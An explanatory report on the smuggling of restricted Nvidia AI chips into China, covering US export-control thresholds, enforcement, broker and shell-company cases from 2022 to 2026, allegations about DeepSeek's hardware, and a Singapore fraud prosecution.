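# Smuggling of Advanced AI Chips into China under US Export Controls

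## What the export controls forbid and who enforces them

Smuggling advanced AI chips into China means physically moving restricted processors, most of them Nvidia products, into the country without the license that US law requires. The United States introduced the requirement in October 2022 to limit China's ability to train powerful AI systems, especially ones with military uses, and has repeatedly changed the details since. Restricted chips have continued to reach China despite the requirement. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that the chips smuggled in through the end of 2025 had as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

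Whether a shipment counts as smuggling depends on the chip, the date, the buyer and the route. Some servers that a Chinese company could legally import in September 2023 became contraband a few weeks later, and some chips that were contraband in 2024 have been eligible for licensed sale since January 2026.

### Chips, servers and the supply chain

The AI chips in this trade are nearly always graphics processing units, or GPUs. GPUs were first made for video games, but they suit AI because they carry out many multiplications at once, and multiplication is most of the work in training or running a large model. A data-center GPU also has fast memory stacked beside the processor and high-speed links to other GPUs, since thousands of them have to exchange results constantly during training. US rules have targeted arithmetic speed, links and memory at different times.

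The export controls cover finished AI servers as well as the chips inside them. Few buyers handle bare chips. Nvidia designs the GPU, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and Nvidia sells it, often on a board of eight, to a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Aivres. The server maker adds ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling, then sells the finished server to a data-center operator or to a distributor who resells it. An AI server can weigh more than 100 kilograms and cost several hundred thousand dollars.

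A server may change hands several times between Nvidia's own sale and the data center, and each seller knows mainly what the next buyer has written on a form. Fortune (2025) reported that customers with billing addresses in Singapore brought Nvidia $10.1 billion in one quarter of 2025, and that Nvidia described the goods behind such revenue as "almost always shipped elsewhere." Multinational companies routinely and lawfully bill in one country and ship to another, so sales records alone cannot expose diversion, the sending of a controlled item to a buyer or country other than the declared one.

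### How the rules measure a chip

The central figure is total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers in those operations:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by bit length offsets that advantage. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and about half as many at 16 bits, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 either way. If a chip's results differ by bit length, the highest one counts. The calculation must use the "dense" speed, which excludes the gain from skipping zeros. Much of Nvidia's marketing includes that gain, which doubles the figure.

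A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a manufacturer could stay under a TPP limit by selling small, efficient chips that customers could combine in large numbers.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 0.32 |
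| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 1 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 0.15 |

Researchers use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, to add up shipments of different chips, but the unit has no legal force. Epoch AI bases it on dense 8-bit speed, so 60 A100s count as 19 H100e. The unit ignores memory, which matters especially for the H20. That chip has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but moves data in and out of memory faster. Memory is often the bottleneck when running a model rather than training one, and in those cases an H20 is worth much more than 0.15 of an H100.

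### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Its October 2022 version required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip had both a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated with essentially the TPP formula, and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 slightly exceeded the first threshold and exactly met the second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year.

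In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test. The strictest controls now covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. BIS added a lower tier for chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send lower-tier chips to China if they first notified BIS and it did not object. The A800 and H800 were now off limits. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just outside both tiers.

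| Date | Rule | Effect on Nvidia's chips | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License for China above 4,800 performance and 600 GB/s link speed | Covers A100 and H100; A800 and H800 escape | The October 2023 tests replaced these |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density replace the link test; the license requirement extends to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate | Adds A800 and H800; H20 escapes | Thresholds in force |
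| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule": licensing for advanced chips worldwide | All advanced chips | BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | BIS tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a license | H20 | Washington relented in July 2025; Beijing then restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of licenses for China | H200 and weaker chips | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 |
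| November 2026 | New controls on remote access and on five transit countries | All chips above the thresholds | In force since November 19 |

The legal supply of advanced chips to China depends on both governments, as sales of Nvidia's H20 show. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, before the United States began requiring a license in April 2025. Washington agreed that July to grant licenses, but Chinese officials discouraged purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

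President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. BIS had previously applied a "presumption of denial," under which it refuses nearly every application. It now judges an application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have chosen the TPP limit to fit particular products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200. Nvidia's newer B200, from its Blackwell generation, has a TPP of around 36,000 and remains under the presumption of denial.

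Under these conditions, the exporter must certify that American customers will face no delays, that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. Only exports from the United States qualify, so a dealer who wants to send H200s to China from Singapore or Malaysia still faces the presumption of denial.

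The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to AI chips throughout as "Super Intelligence" or "SI" semiconductors, because Executive Order 14434 substitutes those terms for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in government documents.

### What makes a shipment a crime

The controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States, such as a Texas company sending H100 servers to Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as a Malaysian company forwarding the servers to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, such as the Malaysian company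 handing the servers to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. All three examples require a license.

US law applies to the Malaysian company even if the chips never entered the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the same regulations to items made abroad with certain American technology or software, including the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. US prosecutors can charge someone in Shenzhen, but they can rarely bring that person to trial.

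License requirements also depend on the buyer. A company headquartered in China needs a license for restricted chips even if it takes delivery in another country, which is one reason smugglers use front companies that pose as the buyer or user to hide the real one. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license even for many goods that others in the same country can buy without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The list changes little for an H100 going to China, because the chip needs a license anyway, but it has more effect on weaker chips and on listed companies outside China.

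Several of the rules depend on "knowledge," which the regulations define broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A distributor who asks no questions about an order for 500 servers from a month-old company with no data center may have knowledge in this sense.

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. The statute also punishes attempts, conspiracies and helping someone else commit a violation, so the goods need not have reached China. It separately bars lying to BIS and dealing in goods that one knows to be the subject of a violation.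 Prosecutors often add charges under other laws, such as smuggling goods out of the United States or filing false export declarations.

Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. BIS has its own investigators, who work with Homeland Security agents and the FBI. It can impose civil fines, generally without proving bad intent, or cut a company off from American exports. BIS also decides on export licenses, so it both polices and approves the trade. This dual role became a point of friction in 2026, when The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

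Much of what the public knows about smuggling comes from indictments, which set out prosecutors' allegations and the charges a grand jury approved. A guilty plea or trial verdict is much stronger evidence, though a plea establishes only the facts the defendant admits.

### Smuggling, legal sales and rental

Smuggling is one of three channels through which Chinese companies get computing power from American chips, and the only one in which the hardware enters China in violation of US law. Chinese law does not prohibit reselling export-controlled chips, so dealers advertise them fairly openly in what journalists call the gray market. A resale within China is still an unlicensed in-country transfer under US law, but the United States has almost no means of stopping it.

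The second channel is legal sale, which includes chips below the thresholds and the licensed H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker, export-compliant product, with a combined list price above $35 billion. For the H200, the official figures differ widely from the actual ones.

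In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish normally confidential licensing records. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Approval only permits a shipment, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped."

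H200 deliveries came late and then stopped. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Around 600,000 more, a figure two unnamed people gave Reuters, remained in Hong Kong because Beijing, wary of dependence on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to October 25. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping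 them but did not explain why or for how long (AsiaOne 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

No public source gives a total for 2026 in chips. Assuming an H200 sells for $25,000 to $30,000, $2.4 billion would pay for roughly 80,000 to 96,000 of them. That is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000, which would have cost at least $15 billion at the same prices. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the stock as sales, or the stockpile figure may be too high. The difference matters because 600,000 H200s would supply about as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100e. The number of licensed H200s in use in mainland China by November was probably in the tens of thousands, a small fraction of what Washington had approved.

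The third channel is rental. A Chinese company can rent chips in a data center in Malaysia, for example, and use them over a network without owning them or bringing them into China. As of April 2026, US rules generally permitted this, subject to limits on end use and checks against sanctions lists, even though the same company would have needed a license to buy the same chips for the same building. BIS began to close that gap in November 2026 by requiring licenses for chips in foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Counts of smuggled chips therefore need to distinguish servers that may have been moved from Malaysia to China from those that remain in Malaysia and may be serving Chinese customers legally.

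## From single cards to server shipments, 2022 to 2024

The trade began with single cards, each a GPU on a board that plugs into an ordinary computer. A traveler can carry several in a suitcase. By spring 2024, brokers were selling servers by the hundred. Most public knowledge of these years comes from journalists who interviewed sellers, looked at their stock and messages, and read Chinese procurement records. US criminal cases also cover part of this period. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner have pleaded guilty over exports that began in October 2024, according to the US Department of Justice.

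### Dealers, couriers and tenders

In June 2023, Reuters reporters looked for restricted chips in SEG Plaza, a Shenzhen skyscraper with small electronics shops on its first ten floors. Dealers did not display the chips but would discuss them with customers who asked discreetly. Two quoted $20,000 for an A100, about double the usual price (*Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, 2023). The reporters spoke with ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China, who said small numbers of A100s were easy to get. Only one vendor could supply the newer H100.

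Buyers ordered only a few chips at a time. Ivan Lau, co-founder of a Hong Kong startup, wanted two to four A100s, and sellers told him to expect no warranty or support. A university economics department in Hong Kong had bought four. Vendors said their usual customers were app developers, startups, researchers and gamers, and one also mentioned local authorities. China's largest technology companies had little need for these dealers because they could still legally buy the A800 and H800 in bulk.

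Dealers bought surplus chips that came onto the market after Nvidia had filled large American orders, or imported chips through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Neither source supplied close to the 30,000 A100s that the research firm TrendForce estimated a model similar to OpenAI's GPT would require. Some vendors warned Reuters that sellers were passing off refurbished chips as A100s.

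That fall, a 26-year-old Chinese student in Singapore packed six Nvidia chips in his luggage for a trip home. A college connection had asked him to take them and paid him $100 for each, he later told reporters for The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024). The chips came from a Singapore broker called "Brother Jiang," and Epoch AI counts them as A100s. Resellers were asking $22,500 for an A100 the following summer. At that price, the six would have sold for $135,000, more than 200 times the $600 the student earned.

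Public institutions published tenders for equipment, which recorded some of the purchases. A January 2024 Reuters review of these documents, summarized by the technology news site Notebookcheck, found that Chinese companies, universities and government bodies had obtained small quantities of A100, A800, H800 and H100 chips. In April 2024, Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* described further purchases that universities and research institutes made through resellers after Washington widened the ban. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the main buyers in the procurement documents that The Wall Street Journal reviewed.

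Nvidia never officially shipped the H100 to China, so the H100s bought there had almost certainly come in without a license. The other models could have arrived legally before the US banned their export.

Some of these buyers had military connections. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, says that, working with the New York Times, it identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began. Swanson and Fu reported in the newspaper's August 2024 investigation, *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, that the US government had flagged some of them as helping the Chinese military. Chinese military units had also acquired American AI chips before October 2022, despite restrictions on military users. Other Chinese customers could then buy the same chips legally, so the military only had to divert them within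 China.

### The October 2023 forecast

On October 4, 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study of how the trade might develop. Grunewald and Aird guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would enter China that year, with a 95% interval from 25 to 5,000. They attributed most of the smuggling to a general shortage of chips, and wrote that there would be almost no smuggling of A100s and H100s if Chinese buyers could get enough A800s and H800s.

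They expected larger schemes later. Their central estimate was that smugglers could bring in 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they aimed for large volumes and Washington took no new countermeasures. The interval ran from 150 to 200,000, and they saw about a one-in-five chance of more than 25,000. They based these figures partly on two imagined operations:

- **Many shell companies.** A shell company exists on paper and does no real business. Smugglers would set up several in each of several countries, and each would buy around 100 GPUs a year from local distributors, who rarely investigate small orders closely. The central estimate for such a network was 1,500 GPUs in 2025.
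- **A few real cloud companies.** About two firms at a time would rent out some GPUs as a genuine business. Each would buy around 8,000 a year directly from Nvidia or a server maker and send roughly 80% to China. The remaining chips would give customers and inspectors something to see. The central estimate was 14,000.

The split reflected how Nvidia sold its chips. A buyer could buy from a distributor with little or no contact with Nvidia, but distributors seldom stocked many GPUs. A large order through a server maker usually involved Nvidia too, and Grunewald and Aird expected Nvidia to vet the customer, so they assumed that bulk buying required a functioning business.

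On October 24, 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a follow-up paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. It estimated that smuggling could reach thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. The paper attributed most of the smuggling so far to independent entrepreneurs and gave three reasons to expect more organized efforts. China would want more computing power as AI improved, the fixed US thresholds would leave legal chips further and further behind, and rising global production would create more chances to divert chips.

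Grunewald and Aird correctly forecast the direction of smuggling and most of its methods. Their list of ten likely transit countries included Singapore and Malaysia, they expected buyers to prefer complete servers, and they foresaw the use of shell companies and rented data-center space as cover. But they underestimated the pace. By May 2024, one broker's warehouse in Hong Kong held 4,800 H100s, nearly as many chips as their central estimate for all of 2025. Their interval extended far higher, but it ran from 150 to 200,000 chips and so ruled out very little.

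The ban on the A800 and H800 is part of the explanation. It came within weeks of the study and removed the legal supply that Grunewald and Aird had credited with holding smuggling down. The Wall Street Journal reported that the ban led to the cancellation of at least $5 billion in Nvidia orders. Those customers still wanted the chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimate that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

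### What reporters found in 2024

Three investigations in July and August 2024 described a much larger market. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and contacted 25 of them. Many of the sellers they verified said they could supply dozens of high-end chips a month. Most took advance orders and promised delivery within weeks, and some offered complete eight-GPU servers for roughly $300,000 or more. The reporters confirmed purchases with Chinese buyers and examined transaction records, customs filings and photographs.

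Brother Jiang, the broker behind the student's trip, said he used contacts at distributors and at companies that assemble computer systems in Southeast Asia. Some of his clients had set up companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam or Taiwan to get around the rules. He found a courier or prepared customs documents, depending on the order. "We don't do big orders," he said. "That would be too conspicuous."

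Vague customs filings helped conceal chip shipments. In March 2024 a Shenzhen merchant received 20 Nvidia GPUs from Singapore and another 40 from a Taiwan-based exporter. The filings did not give the model, but the merchant told the newspaper they were A100s. Other sellers described cruder methods, such as labeling shipments as tea or toys.

*ChinaTalk*, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, considered the servers more significant than the suitcase. Its piece *Smuggling A100s + Biden and Shakespeare* argued that if small sellers who answered messages from strangers could get whole servers, more sophisticated operators had to exist. Reporting in August supported that inference.

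Swanson and Fu interviewed more than 85 current and former US officials, executives and industry analysts, and visited companies in Beijing, Kunshan and Shenzhen. According to Epoch AI, their investigation found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips and contacted 11 of them. One Shenzhen vendor offered delivery in two weeks. Another said that companies came to him for 200 or 300 chips at a time. A business owner, listed by Epoch AI as Leslie Zhou, said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed photographs and a message between him and his supplier arranging the April delivery for $103 million.

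These seller counts do not measure how many chips were sold. The two newspapers may have counted some of the same shops, some sellers may have had no stock, and some may have bought their chips from others on the list. Grunewald and Fist later searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards, but thought some were probably fake.

The third investigation focused on large brokers. *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu, 2024), an article for The Information, drew on interviews with eight smugglers as well as Nvidia employees and authorized distributors. One broker, a Hong Kong businessman who gave only the name Mike, had 600 Dell and Supermicro servers, each containing eight H100s, in his warehouse when The Information visited in May 2024. He credited "strong personal relationships" with sales representatives at server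 makers and distributors. Other brokers said they sometimes bought directly from Dell and Supermicro but often needed smaller distributors to fill an order.

| Broker | Source | Chips | Servers | Value | Value per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William | Liu | 2,400 H100s | 300 | $120 million | $400,000 |
| Leslie Zhou | Swanson and Fu | More than 2,000 | About 250, at eight chips each | $103 million | About $410,000 |
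| Mike | Liu | 4,800 H100s | 600 | $230 million | About $380,000 |

The value for Mike's stock is the resale figure in Epoch AI's list of cases, which also gives an original price of $180 million, or $300,000 per server. The three deals work out to similar prices even though the accounts come from different brokers and two newsrooms, which makes it less likely that they were entirely made up. The deals may not be independent, however, because Zhou and Mike both moved servers through Hong Kong in spring 2024 and brokers buy from one another.

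The evidence for Mike's stock is the strongest of the three, because journalists visited the warehouse. Zhou had documents to support his account. The account of William's deal relies more on what the people involved told a reporter.

Prices also suggest that supply was growing. Resellers told The Wall Street Journal that their prices had more than halved since the previous summer because supply had become steadier and panic buying had eased. They were asking $32,400 for an H100, about 30% above its typical cost of $25,000. The A100 still sold for $22,500, more than twice its typical $10,000. If its price had more than halved, an A100 would have cost over $45,000 at some point in summer 2023, far above the $20,000 dealers had quoted in June. Prices may have jumped after June, or quotes may have varied widely between sellers.

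Server prices also fell. According to a press report summarized by TrendForce, a Supermicro server with eight H100s cost up to 3.2 million yuan (about $445,000) after the October 2023 ban. By the time of the report in 2024, the price had fallen to around 2.5 million yuan ($350,000).

Dell, Supermicro and Nvidia all said they complied with US export controls. Swanson and Fu found no evidence that the banned chips in Chinese markets had come directly from Nvidia, and an Nvidia spokesman told them the company could not track products after selling them. Server makers often order more chips than they need in case demand rises, industry participants told the Journal, and they too may not find out if a customer sends a server to another country.

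### How a $120 million order reached China

The Information reported that several months before August 2024, an electric appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each for $120 million. The company avoided Nvidia's authorized distributors and went to a broker in Malaysia who called himself William.

William first had the company set up a shell company in Malaysia that concealed its Chinese parent. Grunewald and Fist, summarizing the deal from Liu's article, add that he helped the buyer create a Malaysian website and email address. A supplier that looked up the customer would find a local business with ordinary contact details. William also rented space in a Malaysian data center, where the servers could be kept temporarily after they arrived.

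He needed the data center because the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia personnel, who wanted to check that the expensive equipment was properly installed, according to a passage from Liu's article that Epoch AI quotes. Some weeks after the servers arrived, the smugglers shipped them to the buyer in China. At more than 100 kilograms per server, the load would have weighed at least 30 metric tons.

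The visit could show only that the servers were in Malaysia that day, not who controlled the company that had bought them or how long they would stay. The deal probably became illegal well before the servers left Malaysia, because the real buyer was a Chinese company.

William's method combined the two operations that Grunewald and Aird had imagined. A shell company with a website and some rented floor space could reportedly obtain 2,400 H100s. Grunewald and Aird had assumed that shell companies would each buy about 100 GPUs a year and that only a genuine cloud business could order thousands.

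### Why Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia

Smugglers could buy chips in Singapore and Malaysia and move them from there into China. In 2023 and 2024, a supplier could send H100s to an ordinary company in either country without a US license, so the supplier might not break any law even if the buyer lied about the destination.

Grunewald and Aird thought the most important consideration was whether a large order would look normal. An order of thousands of H100s for a small company in Laos would attract attention. Large orders would look more normal in Singapore and Malaysia, which already imported large amounts of electronics and had growing technology industries. Each also had three distributors for Nvidia or its competitor AMD, many Chinese speakers and a major container port, and Singapore had one of the world's busiest cargo airports. The United Arab Emirates scored well on most of these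 measures, but the US government was reportedly preparing to restrict chip sales there.

Singapore ranked as the fifth least corrupt country in the 2022 Corruption Perceptions Index, a survey-based ranking that the study used as a rough guide to the rule of law, so corruption does not explain its role in the smuggling. Singapore had no export restrictions of its own on these chips, and trade lawyers told the Journal that the student with six in his luggage had broken no Singaporean law. Smugglers who lie to a supplier may still commit fraud under local law.

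Hong Kong mainly served as the last stop before mainland China. The China controls also applied there, so ordering restricted chips to a Hong Kong address did not get around them. But the city borders Shenzhen and has a vast electronics trade, and Nvidia had kept a regional warehouse there until 2022. According to the report that TrendForce summarized, merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia frequently sent Supermicro servers or Nvidia chips to Hong Kong, and traders then took them across the border.

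American prosecutors have since described Singapore and Malaysia as frequent transit hubs for hiding illegal shipments to China, according to Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China*. C4ADS (2026) also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. The average shipment was worth $268,000, less than the price of one eight-H100 server, so small shipments evidently continued alongside the large deals.

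### Why Singapore's revenue figures proved little

Grunewald and Fist treated Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue as evidence that chips were being diverted to China. Singapore provided 18% of the company's revenue in 2024, and its share had risen sharply soon after the ban on the A800 and H800. Yet all of Southeast Asia had only 300 new AI companies between 2013 and 2024, compared with 394 in Germany and 388 in Japan. Grunewald and Fist argued that the region could hardly need so many chips, so a reasonable share was probably going to China.

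The argument depends on the chips having gone to Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Fist refer to Nvidia's "exports to Singapore," but the revenue figure is based on billing addresses. If an American cloud company pays through a Singapore subsidiary for servers that go straight to a data center in Ohio, the sale counts as Singapore revenue regardless of the number of local AI startups.

Grunewald and Fist estimated that the chips smuggled from all countries in 2024 were worth several billion dollars, less than Nvidia billed to Singapore in a single quarter of 2025. Even if every smuggled chip had passed through a Singapore account, most of Nvidia's Singapore revenue would have had to come from other customers.

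This doesn't rule out smuggling through Singapore. Smugglers can bill there as easily as cloud companies can, and the rise after October 2023 was a reasonable cause for suspicion. Delivery records are much better evidence because they track particular machines. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, March 2025) reported that Singapore was investigating whether Dell and Supermicro servers sent on to Malaysia contained chips barred from China. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged three men with fraud, and the allegations concern the servers' true destination.

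## The Chinese gray market in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled far more expensive American systems. Its free chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store within days, and US technology stocks lost around $1 trillion in value, according to Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it said it trained on 2,048 H800s, a chip Chinese companies could legally import until October 2023. Some American executives and officials did not believe the company had relied on legal chips.

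### DeepSeek's chips

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that month that he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not discuss them because of the export controls. He offered no evidence. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips, but its total included H800s and H20s that DeepSeek could have bought legally. Nvidia described the computing power behind DeepSeek's work as "fully export control compliant."

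DeepSeek's figure and the SemiAnalysis estimate could both be right, because DeepSeek gave the number of chips used in one training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated how many the company could use for all its work. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had started buying GPUs long before the controls. It had 1,000 by 2019 and spent roughly $180 million on two data centers, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still considered chips the main constraint. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes him saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

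US officials looked into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Star's *Singapore arrests three in case linked to Nvidia server fraud* (2025). In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek did not comment. In a *Nature* paper that September, it said it had trained R1 on 512 H800s and acknowledged owning A100s and using them for preparatory experiments.

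Later allegations concerned Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the Hopper generation that includes the H100. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips that smugglers had installed in foreign data centers, then dismantled and shipped to China. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation and called such smuggling "farfetched." Two months later a Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say where the government got this information.

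The first published technical evidence appeared in November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start as random values, and traces of those values survive training. GPUs generate the values on many cores at once, so their pattern depends partly on how many cores the chip has. Researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of random seed and hardware layout for ones that reproduced the traces.

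V3 matched Hopper, and the two V4 models that DeepSeek released in April 2026 matched Blackwell. Recent models from three other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, also matched Blackwell. The strongest result for each model that matched Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations, while a search of that size could produce a match of about 8 by chance. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

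This is strong evidence of which type of chip DeepSeek used, but not of whether the chips were smuggled. H800s, H100s and H200s leave the same trace, so the V3 result is consistent with both DeepSeek's account and Wang's. For V4, the trace doesn't show where the chips were. DeepSeek could have used smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia or rented chips abroad, which US rules generally allowed at the time. The larger model, V4-Pro, matched the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mostly sells in liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs. These racks are harder to move secretly than eight-GPU servers, which is slight evidence that DeepSeek used a foreign data center for that model.

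### The Singapore prosecution

Singapore charged three men with fraud on February 27, 2025, weeks after Bloomberg's report on the US inquiry. Alan Wei Zhaolun was the chief executive of Aperia International, a Singapore technology company, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. The third man, Li Ming, is a Chinese national whose case involves a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life.

The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that Wei, Woon and Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, lied to Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by saying that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Li allegedly told Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies. He is also accused of posing as an employee of the company,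 which the police say he controlled.

Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that preliminary investigations found Dell and Supermicro servers had gone to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said Malaysia might not have been the final destination. Because Singapore had no export restrictions of its own on these chips, prosecutors used fraud law. They have to prove that the buyers lied to their suppliers but do not have to prove that any server reached China.

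| Defendant | Role | Charges by November 2026 | First charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | February 2025 |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | February 2025 |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 of abetting other offenses | February 2025 |
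| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | April 2026 |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi, chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering | November 2026 |

Singapore prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the server fraud case involved transactions worth $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). Epoch AI attributes about $250 million of this to Aperia and $140 million to Li, and converts these sums to roughly 10,000 and 5,600 H100s, respectively.

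The newest charges suggest that the Aperia figure may be too high. *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Shi's two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. If each server held eight GPUs, the total would be 7,336 GPUs. Epoch AI's conversion works out to $25,000 per GPU, which doesn't account for the cost of the rest of the server. However, Aperia may have had other customers, and the authorities have said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips.

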